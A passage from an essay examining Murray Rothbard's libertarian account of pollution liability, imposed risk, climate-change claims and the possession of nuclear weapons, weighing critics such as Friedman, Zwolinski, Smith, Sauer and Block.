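The civil standard has a similar defect on a smaller scale. At a relative risk of 3, all 3,000 patients collect full damages, although the gas caused only 2,000 of the cases. At 1.4, none of the 1,400 patients collects anything, although the gas caused 400 of the cases. A court could avoid both errors by awarding each patient damages in proportion to the probability that the gas caused his illness. At 1.4, each patient would receive two-sevenths of a full award, and the owner would pay the equivalent of 400 full awards, which matches the harm he did.

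Rothbard would have objected that this pays 1,000 people for an invasion that never happened and underpays the 400 real victims. He could add that a court may only decide whether this defendant invaded this plaintiff, and that a wrong against 400 people whom nobody can name is too much like a wrong against "society". These objections are consistent with the rest of his theory, but they let an aggressor escape liability entirely if his victims are hard to tell apart from people who were merely unlucky.

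### Many polluters and many victims

Victims of pollution often face more than one polluter. If the polluters acted together, Rothbard would make each of them liable for all the damage, since otherwise criminals could reduce what they owed by recruiting accomplices. But most polluters act separately. In that case the victim may not force them into a single suit, and each owes only for the damage he caused. The victim must also provide a rational basis for dividing the damage among them, again beyond a reasonable doubt. Rothbard admitted that if courts applied these rules strictly, plaintiffs in air pollution cases would generally "be able to accomplish very little", but he did not regard this as an objection. He accused some environmental lawyers of weakening the basis of the legal system because they wanted to make defendants work out their own shares.

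Some damage is easy to divide. If ten factories drop equal amounts of soot on a house, each can pay a tenth of the cleaning bill. Illness is harder to divide. Suppose each factory emits 10 units of a gas, and people fall ill once there are 60 units in the air. Together the ten factories emit 100 units, so everyone falls ill. No factory emits enough to make anyone ill by itself, and if any one of them had closed, the remaining 90 units would still have made everyone ill. Each owner can therefore truthfully say that his gas made no difference.

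Rothbard could reply that each owner contributed a tenth of the gas and should pay a tenth of the damages. He approvingly quotes the traditional rule that people who separately flood a neighbour's land each pay for their own part. This answer is sensible, but it counts each owner's act as a cause even though the victim would have fallen ill without it, which is a much looser idea of causation than "A hit B".

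Separate suits are also expensive. In *Diamond v. General Motors* (1971), a California court dismissed a suit on behalf of more than seven million residents of Los Angeles County against 293 companies that polluted the air, because the suit was unmanageable. If one resident had suffered $29,300 of damage and the companies were equally to blame, under Rothbard's rules she would have to bring 293 cases, each for $100, to recover the full amount.

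The usual remedy for this problem is a class action, in which a few victims sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Rothbard rejected class actions that bind people who have not agreed to take part. If fifty residents sued in the name of all the citizens of Los Angeles and lost, the other citizens would lose their claims too, perhaps without having heard of the case. He would let plaintiffs join together only if each chose to and their cases had enough in common.

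Voluntary cooperation among plaintiffs can help. Rothbard cites the lawsuits over MER/29, a drug that came off the market in 1962. About 1,500 people sued the manufacturer, which successfully opposed a joint case. Most of their lawyers then shared the work and cost through a central committee, and they usually did better than the lawyers who stayed out. But those plaintiffs had a single defendant and knew which drug they had taken, while people in Los Angeles generally do not know whose exhaust they are breathing.

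### The harder line of 1973

Rothbard had once been much tougher on polluters. In *For a New Liberty*, a manifesto published in 1973 and later revised, he calls emissions that injure people or their property, including smoke, sulphur oxides and nuclear fallout, "aggression pure and simple". Nineteenth-century American courts had let factories blight farmers' orchards on the grounds that industry served the common good. Rothbard compared this to judges letting lorries drive across people's lawns to relieve traffic, which would have given lorry makers no reason to keep to the roads. Manufacturers likewise had no reason to develop clean technology. He wanted courts to forbid anyone to put pollutants into the air, and likened complaints about the cost to the argument that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive.

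The chapter conflicts with the 1982 article in several places. In 1973, Rothbard defended class actions because tens of thousands of victims could not practically sue separately. He quoted Frank Bubb, who compared the ban on such suits to a government that protects you from a thief only if he does not also rob your neighbours. By 1982, Rothbard regarded class actions as "the height of presumption". In 1973, he attributed "lung disease and countless other ailments" to industrial smoke, without the caution about causes that he later showed over cigarettes. He also attacked the economist Milton Friedman for suggesting that city people who did not want emphysema should move to the country. In 1982, he thought that people who moved in near a factory should adapt to it because they "knew what they were getting into". These last two positions are compatible if the factory came first, but many of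 the people Friedman addressed had lived there before the smoke.

The economist Bryan Caplan criticized this change most directly in a 2009 Econlib post. He first objects that the 1973 ban would make breathing and talking acts of aggression, because we send carbon dioxide and sound waves at people without their permission. If Rothbard answers that these amounts are too small to matter, a factory owner can say the same about his own emissions. Caplan then argues that the six 1982 conditions "completely vitiated" the earlier position. If a million people pollute at once, nobody can prove that any one of them caused a particular injury, so all of them can pollute with impunity.

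The 1982 article answers part of the first objection. Under its rules, breath invades nobody because it is imperceptible and normally harmless, and ordinary conversation is not excessive noise. But whether noise is excessive depends on what is reasonable for the area, which is roughly the standard Caplan expected Rothbard to fall back on.

Caplan's second charge is mostly right, though "completely" is too strong. Under Rothbard's rules, if a factory sends black smoke over a house that was there first, the householder can still get an injunction without proving that the smoke made anybody ill, and one successful suit may stop the smoke for the whole street. In such cases, Rothbard remained stricter than most governments, which license a certain amount of smoke. His conditions weaken the victim's position when the pollution is invisible, when it comes from many sources, or when the victim wants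 compensation for an illness. These cases include much of the pollution that worries people most. The conditions also create an odd incentive, since an owner can remove the one thing his neighbours could easily sue over by filtering out the soot and leaving the poison in.

Matt Zwolinski thinks this difficulty faces libertarians in general if they base everything on rights. In *Libertarianism and Pollution*, Zwolinski (2014) examines how Rothbard, Nozick and the philosopher Eric Mack each tried to avoid a ban on nearly everything, and finds none of them "entirely successful". In a shorter essay with the same title, he says that banning all pollution without consent would end driving, wood fires, radio and most industry. He suggests that the most consistent form of Rothbard's view might therefore be "a kind of very, very deep ecology". Zwolinski would give up the absolute version of the non-aggression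 principle, whereas Rothbard kept the principle absolute and made it hard to enforce.

### Climate change

Carbon dioxide is a particularly hard case for Rothbard's conditions. The gas is invisible and odourless, nearly everybody emits it, and it does its damage far away and long afterwards. Rothbard did not take the problem seriously, although in 1973 he had accused conservatives who denied that air pollution existed of denying "science itself". In *Greenhouse defects* (1989), a short magazine piece, he asks why it should matter if the earth becomes a few degrees warmer or colder, since its temperature has always changed. He also asks why anyone should care if aerosol cans alter the climate in four hundred years, when people will have better technology and more capital, and he suggests letting the market decide how much weight to give the future.

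Rothbard's theory of law doesn't support these remarks. If a man's emissions flood someone's farm, he can't defend himself by arguing that the sea has risen before from natural causes, or that the farmer's descendants will be rich. He also can't argue that the rest of the world gains more from the fuel than the farmer loses, since Rothbard condemned that argument from the common good in the case of the orchards.

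The farmer may even meet the first condition. Dawson (2026), in *A Rothbardian Approach to Climate Change*, agrees that a farmer deserves redress if fossil fuel users raise the sea and flood his land, though someone who moves in next to an existing source of local pollution does not. A family that worked the land before power stations existed has not come to the nuisance. The invasion would be the water, which anyone can see, and not the carbon dioxide, because Rothbard held that landowners own only as much of the air above them as they effectively use.

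The victim's difficulty is proving who sent the pollution. The Mises Institute has applied Rothbard's rules to an imaginary Mrs Jones in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, whose garden floods at high tide. She sues Chevron, which in the example is responsible for 3.5 percent of the effect and would owe 3.5 percent of the damages if she won. She loses because, even if most scientists agree that humans are the main cause of global warming, none could connect her flooded garden to Chevron beyond a reasonable doubt. The Institute hopes that such a demanding standard will encourage better science, so that people like Mrs Jones might win in a few years' time.

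More science might not help her. Suppose that warming has raised the high tide by exactly 20 centimetres and that the top of her garden wall was 10 centimetres above the old high-tide mark. Then warming has flooded the garden, and she needs no statistics about other gardens to prove it. Chevron's share of the rise is 3.5 percent of 20 centimetres, or 0.7 centimetres. Without Chevron, the water would still have come over the wall, 9.3 centimetres deep instead of 10. Like the owners of the ten factories, Chevron can admit every figure and still deny that its emissions decided whether the garden flooded. If Rothbard applies the old rule about neighbours who separately flood the same land, Chevron should pay its 3.5 percent. If he insists on "A hit B", no emitter of Chevron's size will ever have to pay.

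Dawson admits more readily than the Mises Institute that this is a problem. Because extreme weather varies naturally, any particular storm might have happened anyway, so a strict Rothbardian can never hold an emitter liable for one. Dawson concedes that, under such a strict standard of proof, people's property rights seem "inadequately protected". He considers a proposal by the climate scientist Myles Allen, which uses the same arithmetic for weather as was used for Helen's cancer. If climate change has trebled the risk of some extreme event, the relative risk is 3, and climate change is in a sense to blame for two-thirds of the current risk. Allen thought that courts might one day calculate liability in this way. Dawson doubts it, because he thinks the climate may be too complex for anyone to quantify the increase in risk.

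Dawson also questions how much of the warming humans have caused. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates that human activity had raised temperatures by about 1.07°C by the 2010s, and that changes in the sun and volcanoes had contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C. Dawson relies on dissenting scientists who give the sun a larger role, and he concludes that the IPCC's case is not beyond a reasonable doubt. But the existence of dissenters does not settle whether the case meets that standard, since even Rothbard's standard of proof allows some doubt. Dawson accepts that burning fossil fuels increases carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and that carbon dioxide warms the planet.

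He proposes that fossil fuel producers and users bring a class action against the IPCC, on the grounds that its unreliable advice to governments has led to costly laws. This is hard to reconcile with Rothbard's view. A report is not a physical invasion, and Rothbard would not have allowed a suit even over deliberate libel. If a law forbids harmless conduct, Rothbard would regard the people who enacted and enforced it as the aggressors. The plaintiffs would also have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the IPCC's reports caused their losses, and the class could include only people who had chosen to join.

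Other libertarians think climate change calls for some kind of policy. The legal scholar Jonathan Adler accepts that emissions are warming the planet, but says in a 2009 article quoted by Dawson that the exact human share "may even be unknowable". In an interview excerpted by MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, he objects to a false choice between ignoring climate change and treating it as a catastrophe that justifies terrible measures. Edwin Dolan, an economist whom Rothbard quoted approvingly in 1973 on the benefits of a privately owned Mississippi, has linked Friedrich Hayek's ideas to a carbon tax. A reply on MasterResource rejects the link and urges classical liberals to focus on adapting to climate change, whether its causes are natural or human. Few participants in this debate put much faith in lawsuits. Even Epstein, who supplied Rothbard's theory of causation, argued against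 them when discussing several cities' claims against oil companies. The summary of Epstein (2018) in *Climate Change, The Law, And Economics* calls such suits no "serious way to address climate change".

Josiah Neeley of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further and derived a carbon tax from property rights, citing Rothbard. A critic replies in R Street's *Climate and property rights* that neither property rights in general nor Rothbard in particular supports such a tax. The critic is surely right about Rothbard. A carbon tax takes money from people whom no court has found to be aggressors and gives it to the state instead of the victims. Rothbard had also rejected Friedman's proposal to tax pollution in 1973. Neeley's conclusion is easier to defend if one keeps Rothbard's premise that harmful emissions are aggression and drops his rules of proof. The farmer then has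 a right that no lawsuit can protect, and a tax that reduces emissions would at least partly protect it.

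## Can the line between invasion and risk be held?

Pollution and risk are problems for Rothbard for opposite reasons. A puff of smoke crosses a boundary but may do almost no harm, while a dangerous act may be about to kill somebody without having crossed any boundary yet. Critics argue that a principle that forbids only aggression must be too strict about the smoke, too lenient about the danger, or both.

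If every act that might injure someone counts as aggression, nobody may drive a car or fly a plane without the consent of everyone they could hit. But if an act counts only once it injures someone, a man may play Russian roulette on a stranger, as long as the stranger doesn't notice and the chamber is empty. Almost everybody wants a rule in between that forbids the roulette and permits the flight, but it is difficult to derive one from Rothbard's principle alone.

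### From the laser to the flashlight

The economist David Friedman, a libertarian anarchist like Rothbard, prefers to defend his views by their consequences. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman (1995) begins with a thousand-megawatt laser. Firing it at a neighbour's front door plainly violates his property rights, much as firing a machine gun would. If the neighbour has absolute control over his land, the beam's intensity should make no difference, so he could forbid it even if it were no brighter than a flashlight. He could also forbid a lamp or a lit match that can be seen from his land, even if only through a telescope, because its photons arrive there without his permission. Friedman applies the same reasoning to the carbon dioxide in people's breath.

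One reply is that only significant intrusions count, but Friedman asks who decides which ones are significant. If the owner decides, he can still forbid the match. If a judge decides by looking at the damage, he is judging rules by their consequences, which a theory of absolute rights was supposed to avoid.

Rothbard has a better answer than Friedman allows, because the laser, unlike the match, interferes with the neighbour's use or enjoyment of his property. A commentary from FEE, a free-market foundation, denies that this was a desperate attempt to rescue his theory, since Rothbard had worked out his distinction between trespass and nuisance before he considered radio waves. But the distinction doesn't work well for light, because Rothbard treated perceptible pollution as an invasion in itself, and anyone who can see a neighbour's lamp perceives its light. He would have to say, as he said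 of noise, that only excessive light counts, which is not a much better standard than "significant".

Friedman's next example is harder for Rothbard, because the effect is improbable rather than small. A man puts one cartridge in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and points it at someone else's head. Nearly everyone agrees that the victim may knock the gun away before the gunman pulls the trigger, although the chance that it will fire is only one in six. So if shooting a person is coercive, an act with some probability of shooting him seems to be coercive too. An absolute right should still apply if the revolver has a thousand chambers, or a million. A pilot who takes off in a private plane with a range of a thousand miles has a tiny chance of falling asleep, going off course and crashing through a roof. He would apparently need permission from everyone who lives within that range.

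Friedman knows that no libertarian believes this. He objects that the principle offers "no way of getting an answer" about where to stop. One could soften the principle by saying that people who fly planes and light lamps implicitly permit others to do the same, but a defender of taxation could then say just as plausibly that everyone who uses public services has implicitly agreed to pay for them.

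Block defends Rothbard against Friedman. Lester, in *A Critical Commentary on Block 2011*, reports that Block appeals to the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Block adds that we can tell the two ends of a rainbow apart even though its colours blend into one another. Lester, himself a libertarian, thinks this misses the point. Friedman's objection was that an absolute right forbids a laser and a flashlight equally, and he never denied that people can tell them apart.

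Lester would minimise impositions instead of forbidding them all. When two people's liberties clash, the law should prefer the smaller imposition. Forced roulette burdens only the victim, so the law may ban it. Grounding every plane, however, would burden people far more than the slight chance of a crash burdens those below. These results are sensible, but reaching them requires weighing one person's burden against another's, which Rothbard said nobody could do.

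The philosopher Peter Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, criticizes the whole family of rights theories that descend from Locke. People associate these theories with laissez-faire, but Railton argues that, applied to pollution, they would severely restrict the freedom that Lockeans want to protect. He adds that they may also do too little about unwanted risks that never end in damage. Friedman extends the right until it forbids flying, whereas Railton worries about how little it protects people from such risks without that extension. He thinks this should especially trouble anyone who bases Lockean rights on Kant's idea of respect for persons, because a man who gambles with a stranger's life for fun shows him no respect, even if the stranger is unharmed. Railton considers several ways of modifying the theory and concludes that they generally raise more problems than they solve.

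### Threats and accidents

Zwolinski put both objections to his fellow libertarians in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013). On pollution, he repeats that a consistent ban would cover cars and wood fires as well as factories. On risk, he uses Friedman's revolver example and asks what happens if the gun holds five bullets instead of one. He says most of us judge a risk by its size and likelihood, the importance of the activity, and the cost of safer alternatives. An absolute ban on aggression gives no weight to any of these, so it seems that it must permit either all risks or none.

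The libertarian writer George H. Smith replied in a series of articles. In *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, he argues that the roulette case is "first and foremost a threat" and not mainly a matter of risk. The victim may defend himself as soon as someone points the gun at him, however many bullets it holds. He could even shoot a man whose revolver, unknown to him, was empty. Smith treats accidents differently. If someone forces you at gunpoint to walk a narrow plank across a chasm and you fall, he says, nobody would call your death an accident, because that person coerced you into taking the risk. Drivers and pilots do not coerce anyone. Smith says people who dislike the risks of driving can stay off the road, and people who fear that a plane will hit their house can move.

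This mostly answers the example Zwolinski gave. Pointing a gun at someone's head is an overt act by Rothbard's own test, so his principle condemns it whether the gun holds one bullet or five, without having to condemn every flight.

Smith is less convincing on accidents. He has a point about drivers, who arguably accept the risks of the road. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (Sauer 1982) likewise holds that the risks of using a road arise from agreement and are not imposed. But a family asleep under a flight path may have agreed to nothing. Smith is right that they do not own the airspace, but they do own the house a falling plane would hit. Rothbard gave existing householders priority over a new airport even when the only problem was noise, so it would be odd to tell them to move when the danger is a crash.

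Smith's two categories also leave out people who knowingly endanger others without wanting to hurt or frighten them. The owner of the warehouse full of explosives is not threatening his neighbours. But if he has known for years that it might blow up, calling the explosion an accident does not settle whether his neighbours had a right to stop him beforehand.

### A rifle behind a curtain

Smith's reply works because the victim can see the gun. Suppose instead that Carl keeps a silenced rifle behind a curtain in his own house, aimed at a public bench where Alice eats her lunch. At noon a machine picks a random number from one to six and fires the rifle only if the number is six. On Monday it picks three. Alice leaves unharmed and never learns what happened, and Carl takes the machine apart that afternoon.

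Smith describes pointing a gun as an act that "any reasonable person would interpret as a serious threat", but on Monday the rifle was hidden, so nobody could interpret it as a threat. He could answer that a reasonable person who *knew* about the rifle would call it one. This is plausible, and it fits Fegley and Dominiak's argument in *Property Rights and Gun Control* that other people's subjective claims of feeling threatened cannot decide whether possessing a weapon is an aggression. But on this answer, Carl's offence is the danger he created, whether or not it frightened anyone. Smith had said that the case involved far more than a risk, and it is hard to say what else it involved while the rifle was hidden.

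Rothbard's overt-act test does somewhat better, since it looks at what Carl did. The rifle was loaded and aimed, so a visitor who found it at 11:59 would have been entitled to smash it. After noon, however, the test is of little use. The bullet never left the barrel, Alice felt no fear, and no attack is imminent once Carl has dismantled the machine. Even if somebody finds his diary a year later and everyone learns what he did, Alice will have no invasion to sue over.

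The rifle also makes the case easier for Rothbard because it is aimed at a particular person. Suppose Carl instead has a cylinder of poisonous gas in his cellar, with a valve that opens onto the street if the machine picks six. This still looks like an overt act even though the gas isn't aimed at anyone, because once the machine is running, the gas can reach people without any further decision by Carl. Next door, Dora keeps the same gas for her business in a cylinder with a worn valve. She knows the valve has a one in six chance of failing at noon, and she has decided not to replace it. People in the street face the same gas at the same odds from both houses, and the difference is that Carl wants the gamble while Dora only tolerates it.

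Rothbard cannot easily use that difference, because he denied that good faith made Courvoisier any less of an aggressor. If Carl's valve is an overt act and his purpose doesn't matter, then Dora's valve is an overt act too, and people may use force against her because of the odds, and perhaps against the warehouse owner as well. If Dora's valve is not an overt act, neither is Carl's, and people on the street must wait to see which number comes up before they may use force. Rothbard could avoid the choice by making intent a requirement again, but then nobody would be allowed to use force to stop people who were about to hurt someone by accident.

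So Smith's reply works when the revolver is in plain view, but it does not address the gamble itself. To condemn Carl on Monday evening, one has to say that he wronged Alice by exposing her to a one in six chance of death, and Rothbard's principle does not support that claim.

### Punishing the outcome

Some libertarians accept the lenient side of the dilemma. *Risking Aggression* (Borer 2010) replies to Block, who described cases in which a libertarian apparently ought to violate the non-aggression principle, for example by shooting someone else's Coke machine to save the world. Block's solution, which he called a punishment theory, was that the principle determines whom to punish, so a man who saved the world this way might deserve both a parade and a punishment.

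Borer answers that the principle needs no new theory, because people hardly ever know for certain whether they are about to violate it. Shooting the Coke machine violates nothing if its owner would rather save the world. A man who kisses a woman without time to ask violates her rights only if she did not want the kiss. A man who is due to own a house at noon but cannot tell the time may go in when he thinks noon has passed, and he is responsible if he is early. Borer thinks it would be "patently absurd" to forbid every act that merely risks a violation, since every human act does. People may take the risk, but they are liable to punishment if they turn out to be wrong, just as Rothbard said of policemen who beat a suspect.

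This is consistent, and it makes sense of cases where people have to guess what an owner wants. But when the man kisses the woman, the only doubt is whether she consents, whereas in roulette Alice certainly does not consent and the doubt is whether the bullet will hit her. If Borer's rule covers her case too, as his general statement suggests, then Carl did nothing wrong on Monday, because the machine picked three.

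The rule also has a strange effect on anyone who intervenes. Suppose the visitor smashes the rifle at 11:59. If setting up the rifle is not yet aggression, he was entitled to smash it only if the machine was about to pick six. Five times in six, then, the visitor is the aggressor and owes Carl a new rifle, because he has destroyed the property of a man who was not going to invade anyone. Borer could agree with Smith that aiming a rifle is already a threat, but he would then have to deal with the two valves. Block was not persuaded by Borer's paper either, and *Rejoinder to Borer on the NAP* sets out to refute every one of its challenges.

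### A million small risks

Punishing outcomes works best when it is clear whose act caused the harm, as it usually is with driving. Friedman (2013), in *Response to Bork and Landsburg*, says that a driver imposes "a very small risk on each of a very large number of people". If the law makes him pay for the damage he does, a court has to find the culprit and put a price on the harm only when he runs into someone, which is rare.

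But small risks can also add up to a single disaster that strikes everybody. Suppose that a million people each own a machine that has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing the same plague, and that the machines fail independently of one another. The chance that any given machine does *not* release the plague is 0.999999. The chance that none of them does is that number multiplied by itself a million times:

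0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The chance of a plague is therefore about 63 percent. On average one machine will fail, but a plague is not certain, because sometimes several fail and sometimes none does. The chance for other numbers of owners is as follows.

| Owners | Chance of a plague |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

These figures depend on the machines failing independently. If all the machines shared a hidden flaw and would fail only together, the chance of a plague would stay at one in a million no matter how many people owned them.

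Each of the million owners can truthfully say that his own machine is almost certainly harmless, and even that the other machines make his matter less. His machine makes a difference only if none of the others fails, and there is only a 37 percent chance of that, so it adds about 0.37 in a million to the total risk instead of one in a million. As more people buy machines, a plague becomes more likely and each owner's contribution becomes smaller. The owners of the ten factories had a similar excuse, but their gas had made people ill, whereas the million owners can make a catastrophe probable before any of them has invaded anyone.

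The overt-act test does not help, because it applies to one person's act at a time, and no single machine tends "in some substantial degree" to cause a plague. A rule against every one-in-a-million risk would prevent the disaster, but it would also ban many ordinary activities.

The same arithmetic applies to one person who keeps repeating a small risk. Suppose that every night a man spins a thousand-chamber revolver loaded with one cartridge, aims it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger once. He will probably do no harm on any given night, but he has a 63 percent chance of shooting the neighbour within a thousand nights. One can at least call each pull of the trigger an overt act. If he runs a dangerous machine instead, someone has to decide whether to judge each night separately or the habit as a whole, and a ban on aggression doesn't determine which.

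### Can a court choose a number?

Smith is more conciliatory about pollution than about risk. In the last article of his series, he concedes that pollution is the only credible objection of Zwolinski's six, but he sees no reason to abandon a general theory over one unsolved problem. He adds that anyone who wants exceptions must provide "clearly defined criteria" for telling legitimate ones from the rest. That demand is fair, and Zwolinski's essay does not meet it.

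Sauer had tried to meet this challenge three decades earlier. He rejects both extremes as irrational and finds libertarian principles "inconclusive" about the cases in between. He appeals instead to respect for persons, which he thinks means that people should not have to face serious dangers from others, or put up with restraints over trivial ones. He argues that a lifetime chance of serious injury between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is too high, and that 1 in 100,000 is too low to complain about. The grey area is around 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime, or roughly one in a million a year. Sauer would therefore let people get an injunction against a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000 or more, give them no remedy against one of 1 in ten million or less, and have them compromise in between.

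In one of Sauer's examples, a businessman works near a shed of explosives that has about one chance in a million of a major explosion each year. A concrete box costing a few hundred dollars would make it much safer, so Sauer suggests that the company should install one and the businessman should pay part of the cost. The warehouse that exposed each of its neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death every year is at a hundred times his limit. Thick walls that cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 would still leave it at ten times the limit. Panels of experts would estimate such risks to the nearest power of ten, and their decisions would serve as precedents. Once a judge had found reasonable grounds for concern, the person creating the danger would have to dispel that concern.

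James Johnston, an oil-company economist who commented on the paper, complained that it left out the size of the damage. A shed that might kill one man and a reactor that might kill a city would face the same limit if each individual's chance of death were the same. Small risks also add up. If a hundred sheds each expose the businessman to a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, he has no remedy against any of them. Yet together they expose him to a risk of about 1 in 100,000, which Sauer would let him stop if it came from a single shed. A court would therefore need to limit the total risk and decide which owners must give way. It might be able to choose the owners by Rothbard's rule of first come, first served, but it could not use that rule to set the limit.

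None of Sauer's numbers comes from the ban on aggression. He says that an answer requires "something deeper than the existing conception of rights". This need not be a fatal defect. No principle requires a town to set its speed limit at 30 miles an hour instead of 28, but drivers are better off with a definite limit, and the town does them no injustice by picking a round number. Property law involves many such choices, including how long an owner must be absent before he has abandoned his land. Zwolinski finds that Nozick, Rothbard and Mack, despite their differences over pollution, were all aiming for a principle of "live and let live". Courts could use that idea to let people impose small risks on one another and forbid large ones.

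Friedman or Sauer can accept this defence, but Rothbard would find it difficult. He held that every court judgment is an act of force, that force is permissible only against an aggressor, and that custom has no authority of its own. Suppose a court draws the line at a risk of 1 in 100,000. It then issues an injunction against a man whose machine has a risk of 1 in 90,000, but not against his neighbour, whose machine has a risk of 1 in 110,000. Rothbard would have to say that the first man is an aggressor and the second is not. If the court has set the line too low, the court is the aggressor, and Rothbard's principle gives no way to tell whether it has.

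Rothbard would do better to keep the overt act as his line and defend it as the clearest one available. With that line, people know in advance what they may do, and officials have less room for the abuses he feared. This is a serious argument, even though the line blurs in cases like Carl's and Dora's. But it defends the line by its results, which include the disasters the line allows as well as the abuses it prevents. Weighing the two might favour Rothbard when the danger is a badly built wall, and go against him when a million people are running machines that could start a plague.

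## Did Rothbard allow exceptions for catastrophic dangers?

Rothbard wrote at length about nuclear weapons, which could kill nearly everybody, and he was much harsher about them than about bad cement or drunk drivers. In *War, Peace, and the State* (1963), he says that "their very existence must be condemned" and calls disarmament the highest political good of the time. Yet in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he says that simply possessing a weapon cannot be an assault. He doesn't seem to have changed his mind in between, because he repeated the argument against nuclear weapons in *The Ethics of Liberty*, also published in 1982. So either nuclear weapons are an exception to his rule about possession, or he condemned them without meaning that anyone may take them from their owners by force.

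### Bows, rifles and bombs

The essay begins by arguing that if Smith steals from Jones, Jones may fight him off and chase him, but may not bomb a building full of innocent people or fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch him. Rothbard thought people who defended such killing with the slogan "Give me liberty or give me death" really meant "Give me liberty or give *them* death". He held that anyone who uses violence against an innocent person commits a crime, even if he is starving, saving his relatives or defending himself against somebody else. A court may later be lenient, but the victim was entitled to fight back.

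Rothbard's argument about weapons follows from this. An archer or a rifleman can choose to hit only the criminal, but nobody can do that with a nuclear bomb or, Rothbard added, even an ordinary bomb dropped from a plane. (He allowed an exception for a vast region inhabited entirely by criminals.) He considered the impossibility of aiming a difference in kind, whereas conservatives said that nuclear weapons differed from older ones only in degree. He also replied that a difference in degree matters a great deal when it is the number of dead.

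There are at least three ways to understand this condemnation. Nuclear weapons may be wrong because they have no rightful use, since using them always kills innocent people. Keeping them may be a standing threat, like holding a gun to someone's head. Or they may simply be too dangerous, whatever their owners intend. All three explanations condemn missiles that one state keeps aimed at another's cities, but they disagree about other cases:

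| Case | No rightful use | Standing threat | Danger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles aimed at foreign cities | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A nuclear bomb hidden in a collector's cellar | Wrong | Permitted | Wrong |
| An ordinary aerial bomb in a storeroom | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
| A rifle in a drawer | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| A laboratory that might leak a plague | Permitted | Permitted | Wrong |

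The first explanation has the most support in the essay. Rothbard condemns the existence of modern weapons because, he says, nobody can use them selectively. He includes ordinary aerial bombs, which don't endanger the human race. But the second explanation has some support too, because he calls both nuclear attack and the threat of it crimes. A government that keeps missiles ready and promises to destroy its enemy's cities if attacked is threatening millions of people who have attacked nobody. The threat is conditional, but it is hardly one of the "vague future threats" that the 1982 article excludes, since the missiles could arrive within about half an hour.

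The third explanation, danger alone, would conflict with Rothbard's whole account of risk. He does say that mass murder on a scale that threatens human survival "is now imminent", and if he meant "imminent" in its legal sense, he would be treating a high enough risk of war as an overt act. But he was probably using the word loosely. Coyne and Yatsyshina (2024), in *Murray Rothbard on War and Foreign Policy*, quote a similar passage from *For a New Liberty*, in which he adds that if the world were destroyed, socialism, capitalism and libertarianism would no longer matter. In both passages, he cites the danger as a reason for libertarians to put disarmament ahead of their other causes, rather than as the reason mass murder is wrong.

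Even the first explanation doesn't justify a ban. If every use of a bomb would be a crime, it does not follow that keeping one is. Rothbard applies the word "crime" to using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them, and says only that we must condemn their existence. In his theory, people may condemn many things that they may not forcibly stop. He never says in the essay that anyone may disarm a private owner. He urges citizens to press *states* to disarm "down to police levels", which would presumably mean giving up tanks and artillery too, although soldiers can aim those. He could demand this because he thought states were criminal organisations that paid for their weapons by aggression. That reason doesn't apply to a collector who bought his uranium honestly. On this reading, the essay is compatible with the 1982 article, but only because it makes no exception for private owners.

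### The bomb in the basement

The philosopher Christopher Freiman has used such an owner to argue against deciding gun control by appeal to rights. In his example, Bobby builds an atomic bomb from materials he legitimately owns. If honest ownership entitles people to keep rifles, it seems to entitle Bobby to keep his bomb, so Freiman would decide such questions by costs and benefits. An article from the Mises Institute replies that Rothbard's theory of rights does not entitle Bobby to keep the bomb, but this reply depends on turning Rothbard's remarks about aiming into a rule about possession.

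In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Walter Block and Matthew Block (2000) ask whether anyone could use a given weapon purely in self-defence. A bazooka passes this test because its owner can aim it at his attacker. A hydrogen bomb fails, at least on Earth, so the law may forbid people to own one. The test requires only that someone can aim the weapon, not that it be perfectly accurate, since no weapon is.

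Block and Block let the rule vary with population density, because whether a weapon can spare bystanders depends on how many there are. If 1,000 people lived on Jupiter, evenly spaced, they would allow each person to keep an atom bomb in the basement. If the whole Earth were as crowded as a full phone booth, they think even pistols might be illegal. They would also let people own hydrogen bombs for blowing up meteors or fighting giant alien bugs, provided the owners could afford the rockets to deliver them.

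Block and Block would allow nuclear power stations, even though an explosion at one would also harm bystanders. They argue that a law banning the stations would have to ban aircraft, laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses, and even baseball stadiums without roofs, since a home run can break a window. They say the bomb differs from all of these because it is a weapon.

This distinction can't rest on whether the harm can be aimed, because nobody can aim a meltdown. It doesn't rest on the owner's purpose either. Block and Block imagine an "artiste" who wants a live hydrogen bomb only to contemplate it, and they offer him the empty casing instead. The distinction doesn't rest on probability either. Suppose a stored bomb has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of exploding each year, a badly run reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous accident each year, and either event would kill 100,000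 people. The bomb would cause an expected 0.1 deaths a year and the reactor 10, but Block and Block would ban the bomb and allow the reactor.

The remaining difference is the object's function. A bomb is meant to destroy, whereas a reactor destroys a city only if something goes wrong. This difference is real, and it explains why the reactor has a rightful use and the bomb apparently does not. But the same object can have more than one function. In 1966, Soviet engineers used a nuclear explosion to put out a burning gas well. Block and Block concede in a note that someone might set off a very small nuclear weapon in a desert or underground without violating anybody's rights, and that the law could not then forbid people to keep it in such a place. Similarly, a vaccine laboratory and a germ-warfare laboratory may store the same virus, which would be equally dangerous to the neighbours if it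 escaped from either.

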